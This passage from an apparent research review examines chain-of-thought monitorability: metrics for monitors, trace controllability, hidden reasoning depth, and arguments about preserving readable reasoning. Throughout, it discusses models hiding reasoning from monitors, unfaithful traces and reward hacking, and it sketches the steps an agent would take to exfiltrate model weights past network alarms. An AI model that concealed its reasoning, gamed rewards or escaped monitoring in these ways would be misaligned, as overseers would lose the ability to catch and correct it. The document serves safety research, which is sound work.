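Guan and colleagues prefer to measure monitorability rather than faithfulness, partly because they consider complete faithfulness stricter than necessary. For example, a model doing long multiplication may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is then an incomplete record of the computation, but any monitor capable of basic multiplication can still follow it.

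A monitorability score depends on the monitor as well as the trace. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that monitoring can work only if the trace and the output have some mutual information, which is zero when the trace doesn't help predict the output. It also shows that mutual information is not enough, because a monitor may fail to extract the information in the trace or may judge badly with what it extracts.

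In the security experiment by Li and colleagues, the jury had the reference answer but chose exactly the right label for only 42% of one model's analyses. Labeling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. Under a stricter rubric that required quotations from the code, the jury made the opposite error and accepted almost nothing.

A falling score could therefore mean that the traces have become less informative or that the model has become too capable for its monitor. A developer who upgrades the monitor with every new model may also hide a decline in how informative the traces are. Running the old and new monitors on both models would help separate the two causes. The tests also have to be hard enough to show a difference. According to *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, current models have saturated existing monitoring benchmarks, and giving them the trace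 to read is often enough for simple detection tasks.

### Asking a model to change its trace

Even informative traces are less useful if the model can choose what to put in them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of this ability, CoT-Control, in March 2026. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. CoT controllability is the share of traces that follow the instruction. Unlike with the previous scores, a higher value is worse for oversight.

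Across 13 reasoning models, no frontier model scored above 15.4% on controllability, and the lowest score was 0.1%. The models seemed to understand the instructions, since they often remarked in the trace that they were breaking one and then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would raise controllability, but the improvements carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

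Larger models had somewhat more control in the two open model families that OpenAI compared, although the effect levelled off. Longer reasoning reduced control. Reinforcement learning also reduced it in the one case OpenAI describes, where the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths fell by more than a factor of ten.

The test is a proxy for whether a model pursuing a harmful goal would disguise its reasoning, which researchers cannot easily observe. Following a user's harmless instruction, as the test requires, is a different task. A model might be unable to keep its reasoning in lowercase but able to leave out an awkward fact, or the reverse. OpenAI accepts that the test suite may over- or underestimate controllability because it covers few kinds of control.

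OpenAI also says that it doesn't know why the scores are so low or whether they will stay low. One possible reason is that training has rarely rewarded models for following instructions about their traces. If so, a change in training data could raise controllability unintentionally. A developer should treat a low score as applying only to the version tested and repeat the test after each round of training. OpenAI does not regard low controllability as enough to guarantee monitorability, because a trace that a model cannot control may still be uninformative for other reasons, such as direct training on the text of the trace.

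### What a model can do without writing

A monitor that reads reasoning traces can't detect reasoning that the model does before it writes anything. No-CoT capability measures how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The evaluator tells the model to answer immediately and checks how hard the questions can get before it fails.

Researchers often convert the result into a time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks of maths, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. The strongest models had a horizon of about three minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time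 horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) covers only maths. It estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of nine months.

The two estimates of the current level are close, but the growth rates lead to very different forecasts. If the trends continue, which they may not, a horizon of 3 minutes that doubles every year will reach 24 minutes after three years, while a horizon of 3.5 minutes that doubles every nine months will reach 56 minutes.

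The result depends on the prompt. Greenblatt had found earlier that models do much better at maths without a reasoning trace if the prompt repeats the problem. In another test, Redwood Research gave Opus 4.5 a chain of lookups, in which each entry it found determined what to look up in the next table. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model completed chains of two and three lookups perfectly and chains of four more than 75% of the time. The task requires no outside knowledge, so the model must have carried the intermediate results internally. Because another evaluator might find a better prompt, Redwood Research describes the time horizon as a way to find a lower bound on unrevealed reasoning.

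Human minutes are also an awkward unit for measuring hidden reasoning. A person may need three minutes for a question because it takes several dependent steps, or because an obscure fact is slow to recall. A model that knows the fact can answer the second kind of question at once, with little hidden reasoning. An average over many benchmarks mixes the two kinds, but overseers mainly need to know whether a model could work out a harmful plan without writing it down.

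Still, the measure helps with grading traces. Emmons and colleagues need tasks that are too hard to solve without a trace, and a developer who knows that a model can solve three-minute problems without one can exclude them. As the horizon lengthens, the model will be able to solve more of today's tests without a trace, and harder tests will have to replace them.

### Counting the steps between readable points

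The remaining measure, opaque serial depth, needs no test questions because it can be calculated from the model's design. Multiplying the number of layers by the number of unreadable passes gives only a rough figure, because some layers do much more computation than others and two engineers could divide the same network into layers differently.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) avoids the problem by treating the network as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation takes at most two numbers and counts as one step, and operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two results. Adding 1,024 numbers the same way takes ten steps.

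They illustrate this with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies the input and applies a simple function to the result, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. The output multiplies and adds, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps. The total depth is 9.

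Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so the definition uses the shallowest:

*Depth*(*f*) = min<sub>*C*</sub> max<sub>*P*</sub> *length*(*P*)

Here *C* is any circuit of reasonable size that computes *f*, and *P* is any path through it from input to output. Without the size limit, a giant table of every possible question and answer would make any model look shallow. To measure opaque serial depth, someone marks the points in the computation that a person can read, such as written tokens, and finds the greatest depth between one marked point and the next.

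Nobody can search through every possible circuit, so in practice researchers find one circuit and report its depth as an upper bound. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtained

11,322 + 20 × log<sub>2</sub> *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length adds only 20 steps, so in a standard transformer with a readable trace, long texts hardly increase the amount of hidden serial work.

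If a model has recurrent blocks that pass unreadable information from each token to the next, its depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text. If a model keeps a permanent memory that nobody can read, its depth has no limit, because any amount of earlier computation could have produced the memory's contents.

The measure counts how much serial work a design permits, whether or not the model uses it, so a deep model might waste most of the capacity counted. A shallow model might still fit a dangerous calculation into the steps it has. The count also depends on which points someone marks as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no precise technical definition of a readable point.

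### DiffusionGemma under two assumptions

DiffusionGemma, an open text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, shows how much the marking matters. It fills a block of text with random tokens, then revises the whole block repeatedly until the text settles. After each revision, the model passes on the current draft, which anyone can read, and a list of numbers for each position in the block. It builds each list by averaging its internal representations of all possible tokens, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. This lets it keep several candidate words available at once without writing them down.

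*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calculates upper bounds for DiffusionGemma and for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the conventional model it was adapted from.

| Model and assumption | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1.0 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between revisions readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between revisions unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

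The last two rows both describe DiffusionGemma, with the same weights. The count restarts whenever the computation reaches a readable point. If the states between revisions are readable, the longest opaque stretch is a single revision, which is only slightly deeper than one pass through Gemma 4. If they are unreadable, the stretch runs through every revision, and the calculation assumes 48 of them. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the higher figure to about a third, still more than nine times Gemma 4's. Whether the model looks ordinary or alarming therefore still depends on the assumption about readability.

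Engels and colleagues tested the assumption by cutting the hidden lists down to the eight most likely tokens at each position. The model did as well as before on coding, maths and science benchmarks. It did equally well when they kept only the tokens to which it gave a probability of at least 3%. The information needed for these tasks could therefore pass through a few ordinary tokens.

In 800 prompts from real conversations, most of the tokens selected by a probability threshold were guesses about the final text: the word that finally appeared in that position, a similar word, or a word that ended up nearby. Selecting the top eight tokens instead included many that made no sense, because once the model had settled on a word, the other seven were more or less arbitrary. In monitorability tests adapted from OpenAI's, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4.

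This is good evidence for the lower figure, but only for this model. Its design pulls the hidden lists towards the representations of real tokens, and Engels and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning or a different architecture could make the lists much harder to read. Readable snapshots also don't fully explain how the model gets from one to the next. Every word in the block can change at every revision, and later words can influence earlier ones, so the finished text may not show the order of the reasoning.

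The bounds are rough. The same calculations give 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B and 21,235 for the smaller 26B model. Yet the 26B model is a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that such designs probably have less depth than others. A loose bound may explain the mismatch. Comparing two readings of one model, as the table does, is safer than ranking different models by their upper bounds.

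### Redwood's rule for deciding in advance

The tests on DiffusionGemma required a finished model. In September 2026, Redwood Research published a variant of opaque serial depth for developers who are still choosing an architecture. The variant, "natural-language-rooted node separated" (NLS) depth, uses fixed rules instead of judgements about readability.

A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets four conditions. The model must have learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable output there, nearly every token it can produce there must have got its meaning from that pretraining, and nobody may have altered the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. The developer also must not train the model by passing gradients back through the tokens as if they were continuous numbers, since that could give them uses that no human word has. Anyone with the architecture,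 the training plan and the intended settings can check these conditions.

Under the rules, ordinary post-training, including prompting, reinforcement learning and distillation, leaves NLS depth unchanged even if it makes the traces illegible. R1-Zero's mixed-language traces would count as readable, and so would thousands of words of private shorthand. Redwood Research accepts this because it wants to separate today's written reasoning from designs such as the full-bandwidth transformer. It recommends the measure as a complement to direct tests.

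Classifying hidden states as unreadable in advance can overstate the loss of monitorability, as DiffusionGemma suggests. Redwood Research's rules don't count a state as readable if it is made by adding several tokens' representations together. DiffusionGemma's states between revisions are weighted averages of such representations, so the rules as worded would seem to count them as unreadable. That would give the model a depth many times that of Gemma 4, despite the evidence that people can read these states. This caution is reasonable when a developer is deciding whether to start training, because no one can yet know how readable the hidden states will be. Before release, the developer could run the kind of tests that Engels and colleagues ran instead of relying on the assumption.

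### How training moves the proxies

Controllability and no-CoT capability are proxies, because they measure conditions that should make monitoring harder rather than monitoring itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models affect both proxies.

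Pretraining affected no-CoT capability. The better a base model was at predicting text, the better it reasoned without a trace. OpenAI measured prediction by perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

*perplexity* = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub> )

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options each time. If it improves to one in six, its perplexity falls to 6.

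The connection is plausible. Human text often gives results without the working, and a model that predicts such text well has to get from the question to the result internally. But developers usually lower perplexity by using more parameters, more data or both, so perplexity may partly be a proxy for those. Either way, the finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect monitorability by banning latent reasoning, because developers who keep a standard architecture also aim to lower perplexity in pretraining. Developers can measure perplexity before the model has learned to write a trace, which could give them early warning.

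OpenAI found that some architecture changes also improved reasoning without a written trace, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. The reinforcement learning result may be compatible with the CoT-Control study, though it seems to contradict the finding there that the small maths model lost nearly all its control during training. Training on maths alone doesn't reward a model for following instructions about style, whereas a frontier model's broader training might. Redwood Research's NLS depth would not detect either change.

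OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that together they suggest models become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable. GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports, citing OpenAI's own documentation, that both proxies rose in that model while monitoring became less effective. However, the business magazine Inc. Russia reports from the same OpenAI research that, in separate tests, models with more control over their traces were no more successful at getting past a monitor. A rise in controllability is therefore a reason to run such tests, but not a reliable guide to their results.

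### From a score to an acceptable risk

All five measures can show that one model is probably harder to oversee than another. But a developer has to decide whether a particular model is monitorable enough for a particular use, and none of the measures includes a threshold for that. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, which evaluates frontier AI systems, proposes that measurements of monitors could inform how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and what kind. Nobody has yet published a way to convert a score into a level of risk.

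Converting a monitor's test score into an estimate of real harm would require facts that the tests don't collect. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the misbehaviour in a test suite. To estimate how much harm it would miss in a year of real use, a developer would have to know how often the model attempts something harmful, whether real attempts are as easy to spot as staged ones, and whether the model behaves the same way when more is at stake. The monitor could get the same score on a model that misbehaves once in a million tasks as on one that misbehaves once in a hundred. The developer would also need to know how closely the misses cluster, because one type of attack that the monitor never catches is worse than five unrelated misses in a hundred.

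As a partial remedy, Li and colleagues suggest labeling every step in an argument about oversight as supported, unsupported or assumed. If the argument is that a model is safe to release because its monitor scored 0.85, the score would be labeled "supported", but for now nearly every step connecting it to the harm the monitor is supposed to prevent would be labeled "assumed".

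## The argument that readable reasoning is a fragile safety opportunity

No existing measure of monitorability has a threshold for how much is enough, so a developer who gives up performance to keep a trace readable needs some other justification. Korbak and colleagues offered one in a July 2025 position paper, which they revised that December. The roughly 40 authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, but wrote as individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among the paper's endorsers.

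The "opportunity" in their title arose partly by luck. In a November talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) recalled that ten years earlier researchers expected AI agents to reason in long lists of numbers, which would have left people able to judge them only by their behaviour. Instead, developers built agents on models that had learned human language, and those agents reason in it before they act.

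### Premises and conclusion

The argument has four premises:

1. Necessity: on hard enough tasks, a transformer has to write out intermediate results to succeed.
2. Propensity: models also tend to write out reasoning that they could have done internally.
3. Readability: by default, people can understand what the models write.
4. Fragility: the other three premises depend on how developers currently design and train models, and may stop being true.

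The conclusion is that developers should measure monitorability and take it into account when they decide whether to train or deploy a model.

The necessity of writing out long reasoning comes from the transformer's design, in which a result from the top layers can return to the bottom only as a written token. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, probably require planning long enough that it must be written out, but they leave the question open. A model's propensity to write out its reasoning is a weaker basis for oversight, because the model might drop this habit if it learns that someone is reading its trace or if its developer penalises long traces.

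As the paper acknowledges, nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. If most of it comes from propensity, that success is weak evidence that monitoring would work on a future model with a reason to hide its plans.

The argument also depends on the reasoning trace containing information that the answer leaves out. Developers reward answers for looking helpful and harmless, which can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of them. Reinforcement learning leaves the reasoning largely unsupervised, so an intention to cheat can appear there even if it is missing from the answer. This is why Korbak and colleagues trust reasoning models more than older chatbots prompted to think aloud. The older models' reasoning was ordinary output, shaped by the same rewards as their answers.

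Developers have used traces for more than catching misbehaviour. A trace can show that a model recognises it is being tested, that it has memorised the answers, or that it failed because of a bug in the test software. It can also reveal an objectionable goal before the model acts on it.

### Four ways to lose it

More reinforcement learning could make traces drift away from readable language. People wrote or judged nearly all the material used in earlier training, which kept models close to ordinary prose. Rewarding correct answers does not keep them there, and developers are devoting more computation to it. Korbak said in his talk that models already used some words in idiosyncratic ways, but that it was unclear how much this hampered monitoring. OpenAI's tests found no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use, so for now there is stronger evidence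 that it makes traces harder to read than that it makes them harder to monitor.

A developer can also damage the trace by grading it, which is usually called process supervision. The developer might reward reasoning that is short, valid, polite or in a certain style. Korbak cited work by his OpenAI colleague Bowen Baker in which using a CoT monitor as part of the reward made the reasoning harder to monitor. A model trained this way can earn the reward either by stopping the bad behaviour or by no longer writing about it, and the monitor's output doesn't show which has happened.

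Developers can grade reasoning traces during training by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had done this to some models during reinforcement learning, investigated, and concluded that it was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused.

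Training a model's answers puts some indirect pressure on its reasoning trace, even if the developer never grades the trace, because the same weights usually produce both. If the people who rate answers also see the traces, their ratings may favour pleasant reasoning, and a reward model trained on those ratings will pass that preference on.

A less obvious pressure builds up over several training runs. Suppose a developer uses a monitor to find loopholes in its training tasks and closes every loophole the monitor reports. The loopholes that remain are the ones models exploit without saying so, and the next model learns from those, even though nobody has rewarded concealment.

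The remaining route is a new architecture that lets a model do long reasoning in its hidden states. Korbak called this probably the most worrying of the four. Training usually degrades a trace gradually, so the developer has a chance to notice, but a new architecture can remove the need for a trace all at once.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) later identified another cause in rewards that fail to capture what the developer wants. Countering one cause can also introduce another. DeepSeek's language reward counters drift by grading the trace, so a developer who uses such a reward to keep reasoning in English should check that the English still reveals as much as before.

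### Weighing instead of a ban

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider monitorability together with how well their monitors perform and how prone their models are to misbehave. In their examples, a developer might consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that has no monitorable trace, and explain its decision in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) if it deploys the model. If monitorability falls during training, the developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. It might also accept a small decrease in monitorability if process supervision made the model far better aligned.

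Some arithmetic shows how the last trade could make sense. If a model attempts something harmful in a share *a* of its tasks, and the monitor's recall is *r*, then

*undetected attempts per task* = *a* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose the model makes one attempt in 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90% of them, so one task in 10,000 has an undetected attempt. If process supervision then cuts attempts to one in 10,000 but lowers recall to 80%, only one task in 50,000 has an undetected attempt, and the trade is a good one. If attempts had fallen only to one in 1,500, the figure would be one in 7,500, which is worse than before. Lowering recall from 90% to 80% doubles the share of attempts that the monitor misses, so attempts have to fall by more than half for undetected attempts to become rarer.

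None of the three examples is a prohibition. Korbak and colleagues warn that firm commitments to protect traces in their current form could hinder better safety methods, and they recommend monitoring only as an addition to other safety research. They also take no position on whether developers should show traces to users, because complaints about ugly reasoning could push developers to clean it up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly hedges with the words "all else equal" in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

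Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) take a harder line in *Suspicious Minds*, where they hold that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". Their position rules out trading scrutability for capability, but Korbak and colleagues' example of process supervision is a different trade, in which monitorability is given up for alignment.

### Unfaithful traces

One objection is that reasoning traces often leave out what drove the answer. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace in 25% of cases on average and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

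Korbak replied in his talk that critics overstate the problem because they study tasks a model could do without writing out its reasoning, where whatever it writes may play no part in reaching the answer. He pointed to research from METR and Google DeepMind in which written reasoning was more faithful on harder tasks.

The reply is weaker than it was in 2025. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave the small open model Qwen3-8B patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They removed one detail at a time from a record, generated at least 1,000 traces with the detail and 1,000 without it, and compared how often the model reached the right diagnosis. From the difference they calculated the smallest share of correct answers that the detail must have influenced, *R*, much as OpenAI does in its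 intervention tests. The monitorability score is

*M* = min(1, *share of correct answers whose trace uses the detail* ÷ *R*)

If a detail influenced at least 20% of the correct answers but only 5% of the reasoning traces used it, the score would be 0.25.

The score was also calculated using only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without a trace, to rule out reasoning for show. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either as a reason, and both scores were close to zero.

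The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry seem to have influenced the diagnosis mostly by shifting the written reasoning, without appearing in it. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model had instead used its trace for other parts of the diagnosis and added the detail at the very end. They took traces written without the detail, found the point where the answer settled, and inserted the detail there while keeping the earlier reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

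The tasks were harmless, and the models had at most 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues also think monitoring will work when a behaviour takes many consecutive steps devoted mainly to it. They note that earlier experiments that probably met this condition found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability. Planning to break into a computer system plausibly takes many such steps, but slightly favouring one kind of patient or one political party doesn't.

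The best reply to the objection is to narrow the claim. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that traces need not be completely faithful, and that hidden reasoning is acceptable on tasks that aren't dangerous. Monitoring can still protect against harms that a model has to plan in writing. It offers much less protection against small, steady influences, so a readable trace is less useful to a developer worried about those than the necessity premise seems to imply.

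### Decline whatever developers do

Another objection is that the trace will become useless anyway, so it is a waste to give up performance to protect it. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, trace monitoring will probably never be easier than it is now, even if everyone makes the greatest plausible effort. The paper also predicts that within a year, trace monitoring will very likely be unable to do the job OpenAI relies on it for.

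Some evidence supports the objection. Models that get better at predicting text also get better at reasoning without writing it out, and no developer will give up better prediction. But Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's research also links the decline in readability to developers' choices, including attempts to save computation.

Developers can also make reasoning easier to monitor. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, asking a model follow-up questions and monitoring the reasoning behind its replies improved monitorability further. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes post-training aimed at monitorability, though this would have to avoid teaching a model to write only what monitors will approve.

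Even if the decline in readability can't be stopped, slowing it could be useful. Two more years of readable traces would give researchers more time to study capable models with their reasoning in view and to build other tools. The value of the delay depends on whether they use that time. A developer that accepts slower models to keep its traces readable, but does no work on replacements, gains little from the delay. Delaney and colleagues recommend that outside researchers work on ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures, in case attempts to preserve the present ones fail.

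### Protection that blocks better training

In 2023, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* called process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards good reasoning directly instead of assuming that a good result came from good reasoning. A reader quoted this claim in the forum discussion of Korbak and colleagues' paper. A strict rule against grading traces would forbid both process supervision and DeepSeek's language reward.

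Korbak and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with their third example. But it is hard to show that the gain in alignment is real, because much of what developers know about a model's intentions comes from its traces. A model trained to write better traces will look better aligned whether or not it is. In the formula above, *a* would appear to have fallen when only *r* had.

A developer that wants to make this trade therefore needs evidence from outside the trace. It could give the model tasks where cheating is possible and count how often it cheats, judging only by its actions. If cheating falls as much as the traces suggest, the alignment gain is probably real. If the model only talks about cheating less, the developer has made the traces unreliable for monitoring without improving alignment.

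### False assurance

Readable traces might even make oversight worse, because an overseer who reads a plausible explanation may stop looking for problems. Exame reports a case from the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra, in a security simulation, reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking the rules. The reviewing model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

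The case has several weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI's system card doesn't include the number of records in the comparison or the reason the monitor got worse. The two models belong to the same family, and the institute warned that they may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI models to process full traces, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective. In most of OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, monitors did better when they could read the trace. Still, more information may not help, and Davies and Bearman list as a separate condition of CoT monitoring that reading the trace should improve on monitoring actions alone.

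As a simple precaution, the developer can run one monitor on the actions and another on the actions plus the trace, and investigate if either raises an alarm. With the miss rates from the simulation, the pair would miss at most 19 violations in 100, however badly the second monitor did. The pair would also raise more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, the pair flags up to 4%. Korbak and colleagues note that false alarms matter less when the developer can easily have the model try again.

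Under this arrangement, the trace can raise suspicion but never remove it. Korbak and colleagues similarly warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when a model doesn't need to think in writing. The precaution helps less when the actions look innocent and only the motive is wrong. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail in this situation, where the reasoning is the main clue.

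### What fragility adds to the comparison

When a developer gives up monitorability for capability, other people bear much of the loss, which a comparison of the developer's own gains and losses would leave out. An agent whose misbehaviour goes unnoticed may harm the public or another company. Researchers lose a way to study how capable models reason. Rivals come under pressure to make the same change, and a serious accident with one company's model could bring distrust and tighter rules for all developers.

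Delaney and colleagues call this a coordination problem. Suppose there are five developers, and each would save 10 million dollars a year by moving to opaque reasoning. Each move costs every developer, including the one that moves, 3 million through accidents, distrust and lost research. A developer that moves comes out 7 million ahead, whatever the others do, so all five move. Each then saves 10 million and loses 15 million, and all are 5 million worse off than if nobody had moved. With *n* developers, a saving of *g* and a cost to each of *h*, this happens whenever

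*h* < *g* < *n* × *h*

If each move also harms the public by *s*, the move leaves everyone worse off overall whenever *g* is less than *n* × *h* + *s*, but the developer's own gains and losses don't include *s*.

The model leaves out the benefits that readable traces bring to the company itself. Developers use them to debug their tests and to catch their own agents cheating. If these benefits are worth *b* a year, the company gains by giving up readable traces only when *g* is greater than *h* + *b*. If the saving is small enough, self-interest alone would keep the traces readable, and no agreement would be needed.

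Nobody knows whether the saving is that small. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by one of Delaney's team, says that a clearer estimate of the efficiency gain from latent reasoning would be among the most useful things researchers could provide, along with cheaper ways to train models with readable traces. Its author still leans towards preserving the traces but is "pretty undecided". *Caution*, an opinion column in the Indian newspaper Mint, argues that OpenAI has already started a race by releasing GPT-6 Astra. If other developers believe that, each has less reason to hold back, even before anyone has measured the gain.

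Fragility also changes how a developer should count small losses. Suppose a monitor's recall starts at 95%, and ten successive changes to the model each reduce it by 3% of its current value. Each change lowers recall by less than three percentage points, which a developer might well accept in exchange for a real improvement. After ten changes, recall is 0.95 × 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 70%, and the monitor misses about 30 harmful actions in 100 instead of 5. A developer that compares each new model only with the one before it could approve all ten changes without deciding to accept that result. It should also compare each model with a fixed baseline, especially if the earlier design choices are hard to reverse.

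## Deployment stakes and harms that require reasoning

Comparing each model with a fixed baseline shows a developer how much monitorability that model has lost. How much the loss matters depends on what people will let the model do.

Whether to require a readable trace should depend on how much the trace would help prevent harm, as well as on how severe the harm could be. Suppose one agent works on a software company's network, another releases payments for a bank, and either could cause a loss of $100 million. A monitor that sees only actions would catch 40% of harmful attempts by either agent. Adding the trace would raise this to 90% for the network agent, which has to plan at length to do the damage, but only to 42% for the payments agent, which can do it with one command. For each attempt, the trace would then prevent an expected loss of $50 million on the network and $2 million at the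 bank. A rule based only on severity would treat the two agents alike, and the bank would be relying on a safeguard that adds little protection.

### Two questions about a harm

Before accepting less readable reasoning, a developer can ask how bad the worst outcome would be and whether the model must reason at length to cause it. A readable trace protects most when the outcome is severe and the model cannot cause it without that reasoning. Necessity matters here because a model that merely tends to write down its plans may stop doing so. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers chain-of-thought monitoring most effective against harms that require complex reasoning, and expects it to miss harms that do not.

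An error's severity depends on the total harm it causes across the deployment. A $50 billing error is trivial in one shop, but if the same model makes it in 200,000 shops, it costs their customers $10 million. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so errors like this are likely to occur together.

The developer can find out whether a harm requires long reasoning by simulating the situation and running a no-CoT test on it. The answer will change as models improve. Suppose a harmful plan takes a skilled person 20 minutes to work out. If the no-CoT time horizon keeps growing at either of the published rates, it will reach 20 minutes in roughly two to three years.

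Operators can also change whether a harm requires reasoning without changing the model. An agent without permission to move money has to obtain it first, which may take a long and visible plan. Once its owner grants permission, the agent needs only one command. Korbak and colleagues warn that some dangerous actions will need no reasoning, especially as people routinely trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. Tools can also reduce the reasoning required. If someone has already written a program that breaks into a certain kind of server, the agent only has to run it.

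### One harm of each kind

The two questions give four combinations, shown here with invented examples.

| Worst outcome | Model must reason at length | Model needs little reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | An agent smuggles a model's weights out of a company. The trace protects most here. | An agent pays a fraudster. Payment limits and human approval have to do most of the work. |
| Minor | A route planner exploits a flaw in its cost calculator. The trace helps, but checking the results may be cheaper. | A mail sorter misfiles complaints. Spot checks are enough. |

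To steal the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, an agent has to send out a terabyte of data. If the company's network raises an alarm whenever a machine sends out more than 10 gigabytes in a day, an agent using one machine needs at least 100 days to get the file out unnoticed. It has to find the weights, obtain credentials, discover the limit, choose a destination and keep track of which pieces it has sent. Most of these steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

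Even a weak monitor could catch a plan that requires many suspicious reasoning steps. If the trace contains 15 such steps and the monitor has a 20% chance of flagging each, it misses all of them 0.8<sup>15</sup> of the time, or about 3.5%. This assumes that the misses are independent, which is optimistic because a model with a good private code could hide every step at once.

Hiding a long plan may be difficult, though. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report for its new frontier model, the blogger thezvi writes that Argon's reasoning traces are readable by default. According to the post, Argon can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when it has a motive, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. If this holds for theft as well as for test problems, concealing its reasoning is more likely to make an agent fail at a difficult theft than at an easy one.

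The bank can limit losses from the payments agent without reading its reasoning. Suppose the agent approves a fraudster's invoice for 100 million dollars. It might write only that the invoice matches an order, whether it was deceived, careless or complicit. The bank would do better to require a second person's approval for any payment above 50,000 dollars and to stop the agent from releasing more than 500,000 dollars in a day. The bank could then lose at most 500,000 dollars a day without human approval, whatever the agent was thinking. A readable trace might still help investigators, but it would be a bad reason to raise the limit.

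An argument that rests on reading a model's reasoning trace can't cover harms the model could cause without monitorable reasoning. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, a developer needs a separate safety case for any catastrophe the model could cause this way. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

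Some misuse also doesn't require the model to reason. For example, a model can recall a dangerous fact for a user. The safeguards against misuse in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) include safety training, user verification and action against abusive accounts, all of which can work without a readable reasoning trace.

Suppose a delivery company asks a model to plan routes for 60 vans, and judges the plans with a program that estimates their cost. After many trials, the model starts labelling ordinary deliveries as returns, because the program ignores unloading time at those stops. The plan then looks 8% cheaper than it is. The vans run late and the company refunds $3,000. A readable trace would probably have revealed the trick, but so would comparing planned and actual finishing times at the end of the first day. If unreadable reasoning made planning much faster, the company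 could reasonably accept it.

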